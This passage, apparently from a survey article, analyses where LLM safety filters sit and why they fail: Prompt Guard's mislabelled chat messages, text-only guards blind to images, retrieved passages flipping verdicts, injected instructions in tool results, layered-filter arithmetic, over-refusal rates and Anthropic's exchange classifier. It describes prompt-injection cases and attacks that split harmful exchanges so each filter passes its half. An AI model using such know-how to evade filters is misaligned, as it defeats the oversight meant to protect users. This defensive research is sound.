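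While the model writes one sentence, SentGuard checks the text through the end of the previous one, and the application shows only sentences that have passed. Yu and colleagues estimated the delay by replaying responses, which averaged 160 tokens, in 16 pieces each. One check takes 36 milliseconds, so pausing the model for every check would add 576 milliseconds. Running the checks while the model writes adds only 36 milliseconds at speeds up to 160 tokens per second, and about 103 milliseconds at 320. These figures measure the delay in finishing the response. The user also has to wait for the first piece, which takes half a second to write at 20 tokens per second.

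For a few simple policies, a filter can remove the uncertainty by buffering text before releasing it. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) describes such a filter, which makes exactly the same decisions as a specified buffered check. This guarantee covers only a narrow policy declared in advance, and the filter can't handle paraphrases or context the way a learned guard can.

The guard's computing time is a smaller obstacle. Kavumba and colleagues measured between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision for the streaming guards they tested, so a guard can usually decide before the next token appears. Waiting for enough of the response to judge takes longer. A buffer lets an operator use a rule that waits longer, such as a larger k, and so cut off fewer safe answers without showing users more of the harmful ones.

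## Which filters have failed because they were used in the wrong place?

A buffer gives a filter more text to judge before the user sees anything, but it can't help if the harmful text never reaches the filter or if the developers trained the filter to detect something else. Several filters that work well in one position have failed in another for these reasons. One of them, a classifier from Meta, labeled even a greeting as an attack.

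### Prompt Guard and ordinary chat messages

Meta released Prompt Guard in July 2024 to detect attempts to take control of a language model. Unlike Llama Guard, it doesn't judge whether the subject of a text is harmful. Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024), the model's documentation, defines three labels:

- **Jailbreak:** the text openly tries to override the model's instructions or safety training.
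- **Injection:** the text contains commands that seem out of place, or instructions addressed to a language model.
- **Benign:** everything else.

Meta's example of an injection is a line that asks the model to recommend one product over all others. On a web page that the model reads during a search, this line is an attack, because the page's author is trying to influence an answer to someone else. If a user types the same line, it is a legitimate instruction. Meta therefore suggested checking third-party text for both injections and jailbreaks, but users' messages only for jailbreaks.

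This advice appears in a table of suggested uses, not as a warning. Elsewhere, the same document says developers can use the model as is to filter inputs if they can tolerate some false positives. A developer could easily conclude that any label other than "benign" is a reason to block a message.

Users soon ran into the problem. In *Model classifies everything as unsafe*, a summer 2024 discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user named wagnew3 reported that harmless text came out as unsafe when the two attack scores were added together. Other users got the injection label for "How do clouds form in the sky?" and "Explain how photosynthesis works." A question about how many customers a business needs scored above 0.9999 for injection. A Meta employee replied that nearly all typical ChatGPT prompts would trigger this label, and that such prompts still counted as safe when they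 came from a user.

In *PromptShield*, a study of injection detectors, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) found that even "hello!" was labeled an injection. After contacting the developers, they used only the jailbreak score in their experiments.

Using the filter in the wrong place doesn't explain all of these errors. The sentence that wagnew3 tested came from an encyclopedia-style text about a Canadian politician and contained no instruction. Meta's staff agreed that it was a false positive even for third-party text. Another user found that "Today's weather is expected to be rainy" had an injection score of 0.754, which fell to 0.044 when a period was added. A web page or weather service could easily include such a sentence, so the injection label was also unreliable on the third-party text Meta had intended it for.

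Little in Meta's published results pointed to Prompt Guard's trouble with chat messages. On one test set, it detected 71.4% of the injections with a false positive rate of 1.0%. But the harmless items in that set were documents without embedded instructions, so the 1.0% doesn't apply to messages from users.

Jacob and colleagues tested Prompt Guard on whole prompts, which in many applications combine the application's own instructions with outside text. With a false positive rate of about 1%, it caught only 12.8% of the injections. They contrast this with Meta's 71.4%, but Meta counted an attack as detected if it got either attack label, while Jacob and colleagues counted only the jailbreak label. They could hardly have used the injection label, because the application's own instructions could trigger it. Meta's staff had explained on Hugging Face that developers should score the pieces of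 a prompt separately. The 12.8% is therefore a fair warning about checking whole prompts, but it doesn't measure how well Prompt Guard does the job Meta designed it for.

#### What Meta changed in the second version

According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the newer model has no injection label and classifies text only as benign or malicious. Meta found the purpose of the old label "too broad to be useful", according to hipocap's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, a copy of Meta's documentation. The new model is supposed to label text malicious only if it contains an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions. Such an attempt is suspicious in both user messages and documents, so one label can serve for both.

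Meta also added a training penalty that keeps the model from fitting its harmless training examples too closely, which should reduce false alarms on unfamiliar text. On Meta's private English jailbreak detection test, recall at a 1% false positive rate rose from 21.2% to 97.5% for the model of the same size. Meta credits the penalty for this gain in the model card. Dropping the injection label stopped greetings from counting as injections, but it probably contributed little to the gain on jailbreaks, which already had their own label in the first version.

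A drawback of the narrower definition is that the line about recommending a product seems to fall outside what the new model should flag, even when it appears on a web page, because it doesn't explicitly override anything. The new model is also still meant only for text going into a language model. *Prompt Guard 2*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, states that the model isn't designed to judge responses. This fits the results of Mishra and colleagues, who found only a small gain when they gave it the response as well as the prompt.

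#### Training a detector on chat messages too

Jacob and colleagues kept the broader goal of detecting injected instructions but changed the training data. They treat chat messages as free of injections by definition, since a user who chats directly with a model has no application to hijack. A detector that a model's provider runs on all traffic will still receive many of these messages and needs to let nearly all of them through.

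The researchers trained one detector on application prompts and chat messages, and another on the application prompts alone. They set each detector's threshold to produce a chosen false positive rate on application prompts, then used that threshold on chat messages. The table gives the results in percent.

| False positive rate on application prompts | False positive rate on chat, trained without chat | Trained with chat | Recall for injections, trained without chat | Trained with chat |
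|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.15 | 1.61 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.03 | 91.6 | 89.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 75.1 | 65.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 70.9 | 53.7 |

At the strictest threshold, the detector trained without chat messages had a false positive rate more than six times as high on chat as on application prompts. Out of a million chat messages, it would wrongly flag about 3,200, compared with about 600 for the detector trained on both chat and application prompts. A company that measured the false positive rate only on its application prompts would not notice the difference.

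Training on chat messages also lowered recall, by 17 points at the strictest threshold but by less than one point at the loosest. Jacob and colleagues therefore suggest leaving out the chat messages if the detector will only check application prompts. They chose the thresholds on the test data, which they say they should have avoided, so a company that sets its threshold on other data may not get exactly these rates.

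### Text-only guards and images

Prompt Guard received the messages it misclassified, but a text-only guard for a model that also accepts images may receive only part of the user's message.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, tested guard models on 100 undisguised harmful requests. They sent each request once as text and once as an image of the same words, with a short, neutral message in the text field. WildGuard blocked all 100 text requests and Llama Guard 3 blocked 81, but neither blocked any of the images. GuardReasoner-VL, which reads both text and images, blocked 99 in each format.

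Judging by these numbers alone, the two text-only guards might be bad at recognizing harm in images. To check, the researchers repeated the test with harmless requests, some ordinary and some chosen because they sound harmful. The table shows how many out of 100 each guard blocked. The numbers for harmless text come from the published differences between block rates.

| Guard and format | Harmful | Harmless but harmful-sounding | Ordinary harmless |
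|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, text | 100 | 78 | 13 |
| WildGuard, image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3, text | 81 | 10 | 1 |
| Llama Guard 3, image | 0 | 0 | 0 |

WildGuard was inaccurate on text, blocking 78 harmless requests that sounded harmful. It still blocked more of the harmful requests, so its verdicts depended on what the requests contained. On images, both guards gave the same verdict 300 times out of 300, whatever the image showed.

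Zhang and colleagues call this blindness rather than inaccuracy. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 cannot take images as input, and the test software removed the image before it called the guard. The guard received only the same neutral message each time, and "safe" was a reasonable verdict on it.

A developer can often improve an inaccurate guard with more training examples or a different threshold, but neither would help here, because the guard has no information that separates a harmful image from a harmless one. If the developer kept lowering the threshold, the guard would eventually block every request that came with the neutral message, including the harmless ones. The operator has to make sure the guard receives the whole input, for example by switching to one that reads images.

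How much harm gets through depends on the model behind the guard. In Zhang and colleagues' main test, Qwen3-VL 8B gave harmful answers to only 6% of the image requests even without a guard, because it refused most of them itself. So a team that looked only at the final answers might not notice that the guard was doing nothing. By contrast, Pixtral 12B gave harmful answers to 60% of the image requests without a guard, 59% and 61% with the two text-only guards, and 2% with GuardReasoner-VL.

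### Retrieved documents

A guard can also receive too much text. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an application searches documents for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. The guard can check the question before this step or the longer prompt after it. An output filter that reads the prompt with the response can receive either version.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this choice affects the verdict. The researchers added five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful questions from seven benchmarks, then had eight language models answer the longer prompts, which produced 54,179 responses. Five guards judged each question and each response, with and without the passages. Three were versions of Llama Guard, and the other two were OpenAI's gpt-oss models, general language models that the researchers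 prompted to act as guards.

The passages were harmless, so the verdict should have stayed the same. The researchers counted how often it didn't:

flip rate = number of verdicts that changed / number of items judged.

The guards changed their verdicts on an average of 10.9% of the questions when used as input filters (range 3% to 24%). They changed an average of 8.4% of their verdicts when used as output filters (range 5% to 15%). The output test changed only the prompt and kept the response the same.

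Most changes made the verdict worse. On average, 72% of the input filters' changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. The responses had no labels, so the researchers checked 150 of the output filters' changes by hand and found that 64% were for the worse.

Llama Guard 4 had the most trouble as an input filter. It changed its verdict on 24% of the questions, and about 90% of these changes were for the worse. Since every question was harmful, each change for the worse was a new miss, and each change for the better was one miss fewer. Its miss rate therefore rose by about

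24% × (0.90 − 0.10) = 19 percentage points.

Adding passages to the prompt seems to make Llama Guard 4 more likely to pass a harmful question. Of the verdicts it changed, the share that went from right to wrong rose from 55.1% with one passage to 94.7% with ten. A high share alone wouldn't show that passages push a guard toward "safe", because if a guard is right about 80% of the questions and changes its verdicts at random, 80% of the changes will be from right to wrong. But that share should then stay the same however many passages the prompt contains.

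One passage was enough to cause most of the changes, and adding more had only a small effect on the flip rate of most guards, so length alone doesn't explain the effect. The content of the passages also mattered. When She and colleagues replaced the relevant passages with random ones, three of the five input filters and four of the five output filters became more stable, while the other two input filters became less stable. The researchers think relevant passages may distract a guard more because they are about the same subject as the question.

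Their results also show that a guard's stability on questions does little to predict its stability on responses. The smaller gpt-oss model was the second most stable input filter but the least stable output filter. Among the three versions of Llama Guard, version 3 was the most stable on questions and the least stable on responses, while version 4 was the reverse. A company that chose among these three by testing only questions could end up with the one that is least stable on responses.

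She and colleagues tried two general remedies, having the guard reason for longer and using a prompt that accounts for the added context. Both helped only marginally. A simpler option is to give the guard the user's question without the passages, as in the researchers' baseline. The passages would then need their own check, because a document from an outside source can contain injected instructions. Meta's staff recommended the same division for Prompt Guard, with a separate check for each piece of the prompt.

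### Tool results

AI agents read many texts that their users did not write, such as emails, support tickets and notes in a customer database. Anyone who can write one of these texts can try to influence the agent. In 2025, the security group Aim Labs showed that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a user's data without any action by the user (recounted in *AgentRedBench*, Dingeto and Leeney, 2026).

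A company might try to protect its agent by running an existing guard on everything the tools return. Dingeto and Leeney, who work at StackOne, tested four such guards and a new one of their own, AgentRedGuard, on 133 tool results with planted instructions and 110 harmless ones.

| Guard | What it was designed to detect | Attacks flagged, of 133 | Harmless results flagged, of 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
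| Llama Guard 3 | Harmful content in conversations | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller version | Explicit attempts to override instructions | 0 | 0 |
| WildGuard | Harmful content and refusals in conversations | 2 | 0 |
| ProtectAI's detector | Prompt injections | 13 | 15 |
| AgentRedGuard | Planted instructions in tool results | 132 | 0 |

Three of the existing guards passed almost everything. ProtectAI's detector flagged more, but it flagged a larger share of the harmless results (13.6%) than of the attacks (9.8%), so its verdicts did not help tell them apart.

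Dingeto and Leeney attribute the failures mainly to training data, since none of the four guards had trained on attacks in tool results. But the guards' labels probably matter at least as much. The attacks deliberately avoided explicit commands to ignore earlier instructions and instead exploited details the user hadn't specified, such as who should receive a message. A note that names a different recipient contains nothing violent or illegal, so Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had no harmful content to detect. Prompt Guard 2 flags only explicit attempts to override instructions, which these attacks didn't contain. All three guards might also have missed the same sentences in a chat message.

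Another test suggests that Prompt Guard 2 doesn't fail merely because of where it is used. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents also encounter planted instructions in the data they read. According to the model card, the smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 prevented 78.4% of the attacks, with a threshold that reduced the agent's usefulness by 3%. The same version caught none in Dingeto and Leeney's test, but the attacks were different, and so was the threshold, which they left at 0.5. Someone deciding whether to use Prompt Guard 2 on tool results therefore needs to know what kind of attack to expect. It can catch some obvious attacks, but the subtle ones closely resemble the injections that Meta stopped trying to detect when it dropped the old label.

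#### A guard trained on tool results

AgentRedGuard is a small classifier that Dingeto and Leeney trained on 660 attacks and 3,070 harmless items, all in the form of tool results. The 133 test attacks came from four services they had left out of the training data. They then ran the guard in front of three agents, in scenarios where an attack had succeeded at least once without it. Attacks succeeded in 86% to 88% of these scenarios without the guard and in 10% to 11% with it.

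The 99% detection rate is probably higher than a company could expect in practice. Two Claude models wrote the training attacks, and the researchers note that these attacks share recurring phrases and other surface features that a small classifier can learn. AgentRedGuard detected 85.5% and 90.0% of attacks written by models from OpenAI and Google, respectively, which is still far more than any existing guard caught in the main test. The false positive rate is also uncertain, because a guard that flags none of 110 harmless results could still have a true rate of up to 2.7%, and an agent may read hundreds of results in a day.

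Dingeto and Leeney also tried giving the guard the user's request along with the tool result, so that it could detect when the two didn't fit together. At first, this version detected every attack and raised no false alarms. But when they paired harmless tool results with requests from the attack scenarios, the guard flagged 80% of those results. It had learned to recognize which requests came from the attack scenarios, a shortcut much like the one in HaloGuard 2.0, where the prompt determined the verdict on the response. After they added training examples that removed this clue, the guard ignored the request completely. They concluded that a classifier small enough to check every tool result can't make use of the request, and the released version reads only the tool result.

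Other research suggests that results from chat messages may not apply to agents. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, compared several types of injection detector on different test sets, and none was best on all of them. Fine-tuned language models did best overall, but a much simpler classifier based on word patterns was competitive on one set of difficult cases. They warn that retrieved documents and tool results may differ considerably from the conversational prompts that most detectors are tested on.

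### Reasoning traces

The StreamSafe test by Yu and colleagues uses responses that include the reasoning some models write out before their final answer. Three guards that did well on the complete responses flagged about half of the safe ones when they checked sentence by sentence.

The reasoning may not be the only cause of these false alarms, but an operator should be careful about stopping a model because of one alarming sentence in its reasoning. If users can't see the reasoning, the operator can let the model finish and then judge the final answer. An operator who shows users the reasoning should filter it too, since it may contain harmful details even when the final answer is a refusal.

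## What does a filter on each side of the model add?

An operator who checks only the final answer depends on a single filter, which acts after the model has written its response. A filter on the prompt can stop a request before the model writes anything, but it has to predict the response, which an output filter can check directly.

The savings from an input filter are often small. If it blocks 3% of prompts, it saves about 3% of the cost of writing responses, and the company still has to pay to check every prompt. The stronger reason to have two filters is that one may catch what the other misses.

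### The arithmetic of two filters

Suppose a response reaches the user only if both filters pass the exchange. With f₁ and f₂ for the two false positive rates,

combined miss rate = share of harmful responses that both filters miss,

combined false positive rate = f₁ + f₂ − share of harmless exchanges that both filters flag.

Suppose an input filter misses 10% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and an output filter misses 20% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones.

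| Errors of the two filters | Combined miss rate | Combined false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2% | about 1.5% |
| Fully overlapping | 10% | 1% |

In the second row, the output filter adds nothing, because it misses everything that the input filter misses and raises false alarms only on exchanges that the input filter already blocks. The best output filter to pair with an input filter would raise the same false alarms but miss different harmful exchanges.

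The number of harmless exchanges the second filter blocks for each harmful one it catches depends on the base rate. If 100 of 10,000 exchanges are harmful, the input filter alone misses 10 of them and blocks 99 harmless ones. An independent output filter would catch 8 of those 10 and block about 49 more harmless exchanges, or about six for each harmful one it catches.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula for the cases in between. With m₁ and m₂ for the two miss rates and ρ for the correlation between the misses,

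combined miss rate = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

For filters with miss rates of 10% and 20%, the combined miss rate is 0.02 + 0.12ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.4 gives a combined miss rate of 6.8%, more than three times the 2% for independent filters.

### Which misses to count

Multiplying 10% by 20% makes sense only if both percentages refer to the same items. They usually don't, because developers test input filters against the prompt label and output filters against the response label.

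Suppose users send 1,000 harmful requests and the model responds safely to 930, about the share Mishra and colleagues found. The input filter misses 100 of the 1,000 requests, so its published miss rate is 10%. But the 70 requests that get harmful answers may be unusually hard to recognize, for the filter as well as for the model. If 35 of them are among the 100 that the filter misses, it misses 50% of the requests that lead to harmful responses. With an independent output filter that misses 20% of harmful responses, the combined miss rate is 10%, five times the 2% obtained by multiplying the published rates.

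Harmless requests that get harmful answers also belong in this count, because each harmful answer that gets through is a miss. False positives are easier to interpret if a team counts them only on harmless requests. Otherwise, blocking a harmful request that the model would have refused anyway counts as a false positive.

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, show that a count based on prompts can mislead. They tested filters on harmful requests that automated methods had rewritten to get past a model's safety training. For one of these methods, Llama Guard flagged 76% of the responses from Mistral 7B but only 6% of those from Llama 2 7B. Mistral gave harmful answers to 94% of the requests and Llama 2 to only 25%, so most of the Llama 2 responses that the filter left unflagged were safe. But the filter still did worse on Llama 2, where it can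 have caught at most 6 of every 25 harmful responses.

### How much the errors overlap

When Meta released its Llama 3 models in 2024, it compared Llama Guard 3 as an input filter, as an output filter and in both positions. The responses came from the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. The table shows the changes for English relative to the model without a filter.

| | Input filter | Output filter | Both |
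|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | −76% | −75% | −86% |
| False refusals | +95% | +25% | +102% |

These are relative changes. If the unfiltered model wrongly refused 2% of harmless requests, the input filter would raise this to 3.9%, the output filter to 2.5%, and both together to about 4%.

The input and output filters prevented almost the same amount of harm, but the input filter caused nearly four times as many extra false refusals. Meta found the same pattern in seven other languages, where the input filter raised false refusals by 26% to 60% and the output filter raised them by 4% to 14%. In six of those languages, the output filter prevented at least as much harm as the input filter.

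The English figures also show that the two filters tended to miss the same harmful responses. The input filter let through 24% of them and the output filter 25%. If the misses were independent, 6% would have got past both filters, but 14% did, a correlation of 0.43 between the misses. The output filter caught 75% of all harmful responses but only 42% of those that got past the input filter.

False refusals overlapped even more, so the cost of a second filter depended on which one was already there:

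- Adding the output filter to the input filter cut the remaining harmful responses by 42% and raised false refusals by about 4%.
- Adding the input filter to the output filter cut the remaining harmful responses by 44% and raised false refusals by 62%.

The results also differed by type of harm. For hate speech, the input filter prevented 36% of the harmful responses, the output filter 82% and both together 91%. For suicide and self-harm, the input filter prevented 62% and the output filter 31%, and using both was no better than using the input filter alone. These differences could matter because an operator can turn on Llama Guard 3 for only some categories, but the percentages may be based on very few responses. Those for hate speech would fit 4, 9 and 10 out of 11 responses.

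Xin and colleagues found a similar overlap for Mistral. Llama Guard missed 13% of the prompts and 24% of the responses. In 9% of exchanges it missed both, compared with the 3% expected if the misses were independent. The correlation between prompt misses and response misses is about 0.41. Nearly all of Mistral's responses were harmful, so the two miss rates refer to almost the same exchanges.

In both tests, the same guard model judged both sides. A differently built second filter might miss different things, and *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) offers some evidence for this. Yang tested filters that check an AI agent's proposed actions before they are carried out. Two language models each missed 10.5% of 560 dangerous actions, and both missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. When a language model was paired with 174 fixed text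 patterns, which alone missed 13.4%, both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent misses.

Yang also found that a filter's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to what it adds. An extra set of patterns lowered the pattern filter's miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that a group of three language models had let through. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the dangerous actions, yet for each group of three models, it caught two or three actions that the group had let through, on Yang's stricter way of counting misses.

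The pattern filter had an advantage in this test because its developers had tuned or corrected it on most of the actions. It missed 52.9% of the 87 dangerous actions that came from an outside collection. Yang's filters all read the same text, whereas an input filter and an output filter read different texts, so their errors might be less alike even if both filters use the same guard.

Filters with different designs can also fail together because some requests are harder to handle. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven kinds of safeguard against attacks adapted to each one. No pair's failures were clearly more correlated than the results of two separate runs of the same attack on an unprotected model. Differences in how easily the unprotected model answered each request explained 71% of the correlation among pairs without a guard model.

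With all seven safeguards combined, the system wrongly refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with the 60% predicted from their separately measured error rates. Some of these safeguards alter the prompt or the way the model writes, which changes what the next safeguard receives. The arithmetic for two filters applies only when each filter either blocks the text or passes it unchanged.

### When the model refuses by itself

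*How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, an early 2025 comparison by Unit 42, seems to show that output filters add almost nothing. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells its own protection for AI systems. Unit 42 tested the built-in filters of three unnamed cloud platforms at their strictest settings, with the same language model on each. The table shows how many prompts or responses each filter blocked.

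| Platform | Harmful, input filter (of 123) | Harmful, output filter (of 123) | Harmless, input filter (of 1,000) | Harmless, output filter (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 112 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 114 | 0 | 131 | 0 |

The output filters had few harmful responses to catch, because the model refused many of the harmful prompts. Unit 42 mentions that some harmful responses got through but doesn't report how many the model wrote, so nobody can calculate the output filters' miss rates from these results. It describes the output test once as a run with the input filters off and once as a check on the prompts those filters had passed.

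The input filters are easier to compare. Platform 3 blocked two more harmful prompts than Platform 2, but it also blocked 125 more harmless ones. Of the 131 harmless prompts it blocked, 95 were math questions.

A filter in front of the model can also get credit for the model's own refusals. Zhang and colleagues counted blocks and refusals separately when they used WildGuard as an input filter for two models. Out of every 100 disguised harmful requests, WildGuard blocked 28 to 30, and the models refused another 34 to 44. WildGuard accounted for only 41% to 45% of the requests stopped. The models might also have refused some of the requests that WildGuard blocked, so measuring what a filter adds requires running the same requests with and without it.

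*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* measured what response review adds to an input filter in a tiered set-up, which reviews a response only if the prompt's score is in the middle range. The test used 720 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that sound alarming. With response review, 40 harmful prompts got an answer instead of 47, but 10 harmless prompts were refused instead of 4. The review blocked 13 responses, and a manual check found that 6 of them were safe.

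A stricter input filter did about as well as the tiered set-up. With a threshold that refused the same 4% of harmless prompts, the input filter alone let the model answer 4.6% of the harmful ones, compared with 5.6% for the original tiered set-up and 3.9% after the researchers tuned its thresholds. When they chose the thresholds on one part of the data and tested them on the rest, the tuned set-up's small advantage disappeared. The tiered system that did best on the first part did not review outputs.

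But this test is biased against output review, because it counts any answer to a harmful prompt as a failure, even a safe one. In a sample of 40 such failures from the unfiltered model, six answers were safe. The reviewer also received the response without the prompt. With no filter, the main model, the small Qwen2.5 1.5B, answered 73% of the harmful prompts, so the results may not apply to models that refuse more often.

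### Adding filters one stage at a time

*Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepResearchGuard, a system that seems to favor the input side. It puts four guards around an AI that searches the web and writes research reports. The guards check the user's request, the research plan, the sources and the finished report. The researchers added them in that order and measured the results on 828 requests, with OpenAI's o4-mini as the main model.

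| Guards in use | Defense success rate | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4% | 13.7% |
| Input | 45.1% | 6.4% |
| Input and plan | 48.4% | 6.5% |
| Input, plan and sources | 50.1% | 6.8% |
| All four | 53.7% | 6.5% |

The input guard accounted for 12.7 of the 21.3 points gained, and the output guard for 3.6. In Meta's comparison, by contrast, the output filter prevented as much harm as the input filter and caused far fewer false refusals.

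The order of the test explains part of the difference. The first filter's score includes all the harm that either filter could have caught, and the researchers never tested the output guard alone. Meta's results would look similar if the input filter were counted first. It would prevent 76% of the harmful responses, and the output filter would add only 10 percentage points. If the output filter were counted first, it would prevent 75%, and the input filter would add 11 points.

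The output guard was also weak. In the tests with o4-mini, it missed 61% of the harmful reports, while the input guard missed 36% of the harmful requests. And the benchmark includes requests with typos, broken formatting or far too much text, problems that an input guard is well placed to fix.

A filter that only blocks can't make the model behind it refuse less, so the drop in false refusals needs a different explanation. DeepResearchGuard blocks only the most severe cases and rewrites the others, which may turn a harmless request that the model would have refused into one it accepts. Huang and colleagues did not test the rewriting separately. With GPT-4o as the main model, the full system instead raised false refusals from an already low 4.0% of requests to 6.0%.

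### Judging drafts from a small model

If an input filter has to guess how the model will answer, a cheap model can write a trial answer first. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, built a filter that works this way:

1. A very small language model, with 125 or 135 million parameters, writes 20 draft responses to the prompt.
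2. Llama Guard 2 judges each draft together with the prompt. A draft that refuses also counts as a sign of harm.
3. If more than 15% of the drafts are flagged, which means at least four of the 20, the system refuses the request. Otherwise the main model answers, and no further filter checks the response.

The user never sees the drafts, so they can be badly written. Using 20 helps because a small model may produce a harmful draft only some of the time. Suppose each draft has a 30% chance of being flagged. One draft would usually miss the problem, but 20 independent drafts would have an 89% chance of producing at least four flags, enough for the system to refuse. If the chance per draft is 1%, as it might be for a harmless prompt, the system would refuse less than once in 20,000 prompts. Real drafts for the same prompt resemble each other, so the actual benefit is smaller.

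Cai and colleagues tested the filter on two kinds of prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. The drafts reduced misses by an average of 32% compared with Llama Guard 2 reading only the prompt, but the reduction was 57% for one kind of prompt and 8% for the other. The average reduction was 17% compared with Llama Guard 2 reading the main model's full response. The standard deviation of that reduction was 45 points, so the drafts must have done worse than the full response in some settings.

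The draft filter took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds to reject a harmful prompt, and the filter that read only the prompt took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds. Waiting for the full response took far longer, more than 334 seconds in the slowest case. A streaming filter would reduce that delay. All three filters passed about 98% of harmless prompts, but these were ordinary tasks, so the test is little guide to how the filters handle harmless requests that sound dangerous.

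The main weakness of this design is that the drafts come from a different model. The corpus of Mishra and colleagues showed that a request that gets a harmful answer from one model may get a safe one from another, and a tiny model may answer requests that the main model would refuse. A harmful draft therefore shows that a request can lead to a harmful answer, but not that the main model would give one. The filter makes a better guess than one that reads only the prompt, but it could still block requests that the main model would have handled safely.

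### Using the main model's internal states

*Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) avoids this mismatch with OutGuard, a filter for models that accept both images and text. OutGuard relies on the main model's own internal states, which are the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token.

Li and Zhan trained a small classifier for each layer. With h_i for the internal state of token i and a_i for a weight that the classifier learns to assign to it, the classifier first computes

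z = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + a_N h_N,

where N is the number of tokens in the response. It then predicts from z whether the response is harmful. The weights let it focus on the few tokens that matter, since most words in a harmful response are harmless. The layers that did best on separate data then vote on the verdict. In training, a refusal or a warning counts as safe even if the request was harmful.

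On LLaVA 1.6, an open model for images and text, OutGuard missed 5.5% of the harmful responses and flagged 7.5% of the harmless ones. Li and Zhan compared it with LoD, an older detector that also uses internal states but is designed to detect harmful requests. LoD missed only 0.3% of the harmful responses but flagged 62.5% of the harmless ones. After they retrained LoD on the response labels, it missed 9.5% and flagged 11.2%. Most of the reduction in false positives therefore came from changing the label, not from OutGuard's design.

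OutGuard did less well on unfamiliar data, where it flagged 20.8% of LLaVA's harmless responses. On harmless questions from XSTest that sound dangerous, its false refusal rate was 58% with LLaVA and 63% with Qwen 3.5. These were the lowest rates of the six methods compared, but OutGuard still refused most of the questions.

It is also unclear how early OutGuard can act. According to the abstract, it predicts whether a response will be unsafe before the model has finished writing it. But the method that Li and Zhan define uses the internal states of all N tokens in the response, so it needs the complete text. In that form, it has the accuracy of an output filter but doesn't save the computation used to write the response. It adds about 0.2 seconds per decision and 1.4 gigabytes of memory to the 13.2 that LLaVA needs. Anthropic's probes, by contrast, score each token as the model writes it.

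### Where companies put their filters

The September 2024 version of Google's guidance for developers recommends filters on both sides of the model. Input filters keep out content that an application isn't meant to handle and often detect attempts to get around its policies. Output filters support the model's safety training by catching violations in its responses. Google recommends classifiers that cover all of an application's policies. Its open guard, ShieldGemma, can classify text from the user, the model or a mixture of the two.

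Google also warns in its guidance that too much filtering can cause harm and make an application less useful. It advises developers to review cases where a filter blocks too much, and to plan what the user sees when the filter blocks a response.

Azure and Amazon's Bedrock also offer filters on both sides. Anthropic's researchers have replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier for weapons-related requests.

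## Should one classifier read the prompt and the response together?

Anthropic's first system, published in January 2025, had separate filters for prompts and responses, and the response filter never saw the prompt. The company changed this after testers produced harmful exchanges that got past both filters.

### The two filters of 2025

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) named their filters after a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the main model may help with. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with acquiring restricted chemicals. The researchers used a language model without safety training to write both allowed and forbidden questions and answers, then trained both classifiers on them.

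The output classifier was a streaming filter that estimated after every token whether the full response would be harmful. It did not read the prompt, so text in the prompt could not influence it directly. This was useful because many attempts to get past a model's safety training depend on such text. But a response may be hard to judge without the prompt, so the researchers trained the input classifier to block prompts designed to make the response unreadable on its own.

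About 183 active testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to break an early version. None found a single method that got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. On a sample of the testers' prompts, the success rate was 14% with only the main model's safety training in place. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. However, this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

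A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, was practical enough for a real service. It raised the refusal rate on Claude's traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in the 5,000 conversations Sharma and colleagues measured. It also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

### Harm that depends on both texts

Suppose a model answers, "Yes, but add the second one slowly." The advice could be about pancake batter or explosives, and a filter that reads only the response can't distinguish the two. A filter that reads only the prompt can miss a dangerous request, because sometimes the danger isn't clear until the model starts to answer.

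Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could exploit both gaps, so that each filter passed its half of a harmful exchange. The attacks also made the main model less capable. Under two of them, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% and 32%. The attacker's answers may therefore be less reliable, but the damage seems to vary by attack, and the researchers expect attackers to find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

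To close these gaps, Anthropic replaced the pair with an exchange classifier. As the main model writes, this classifier reads the new tokens in batches and stores its earlier computations, so it doesn't reprocess the whole prompt for each batch.

### How strong is the evidence for the change?

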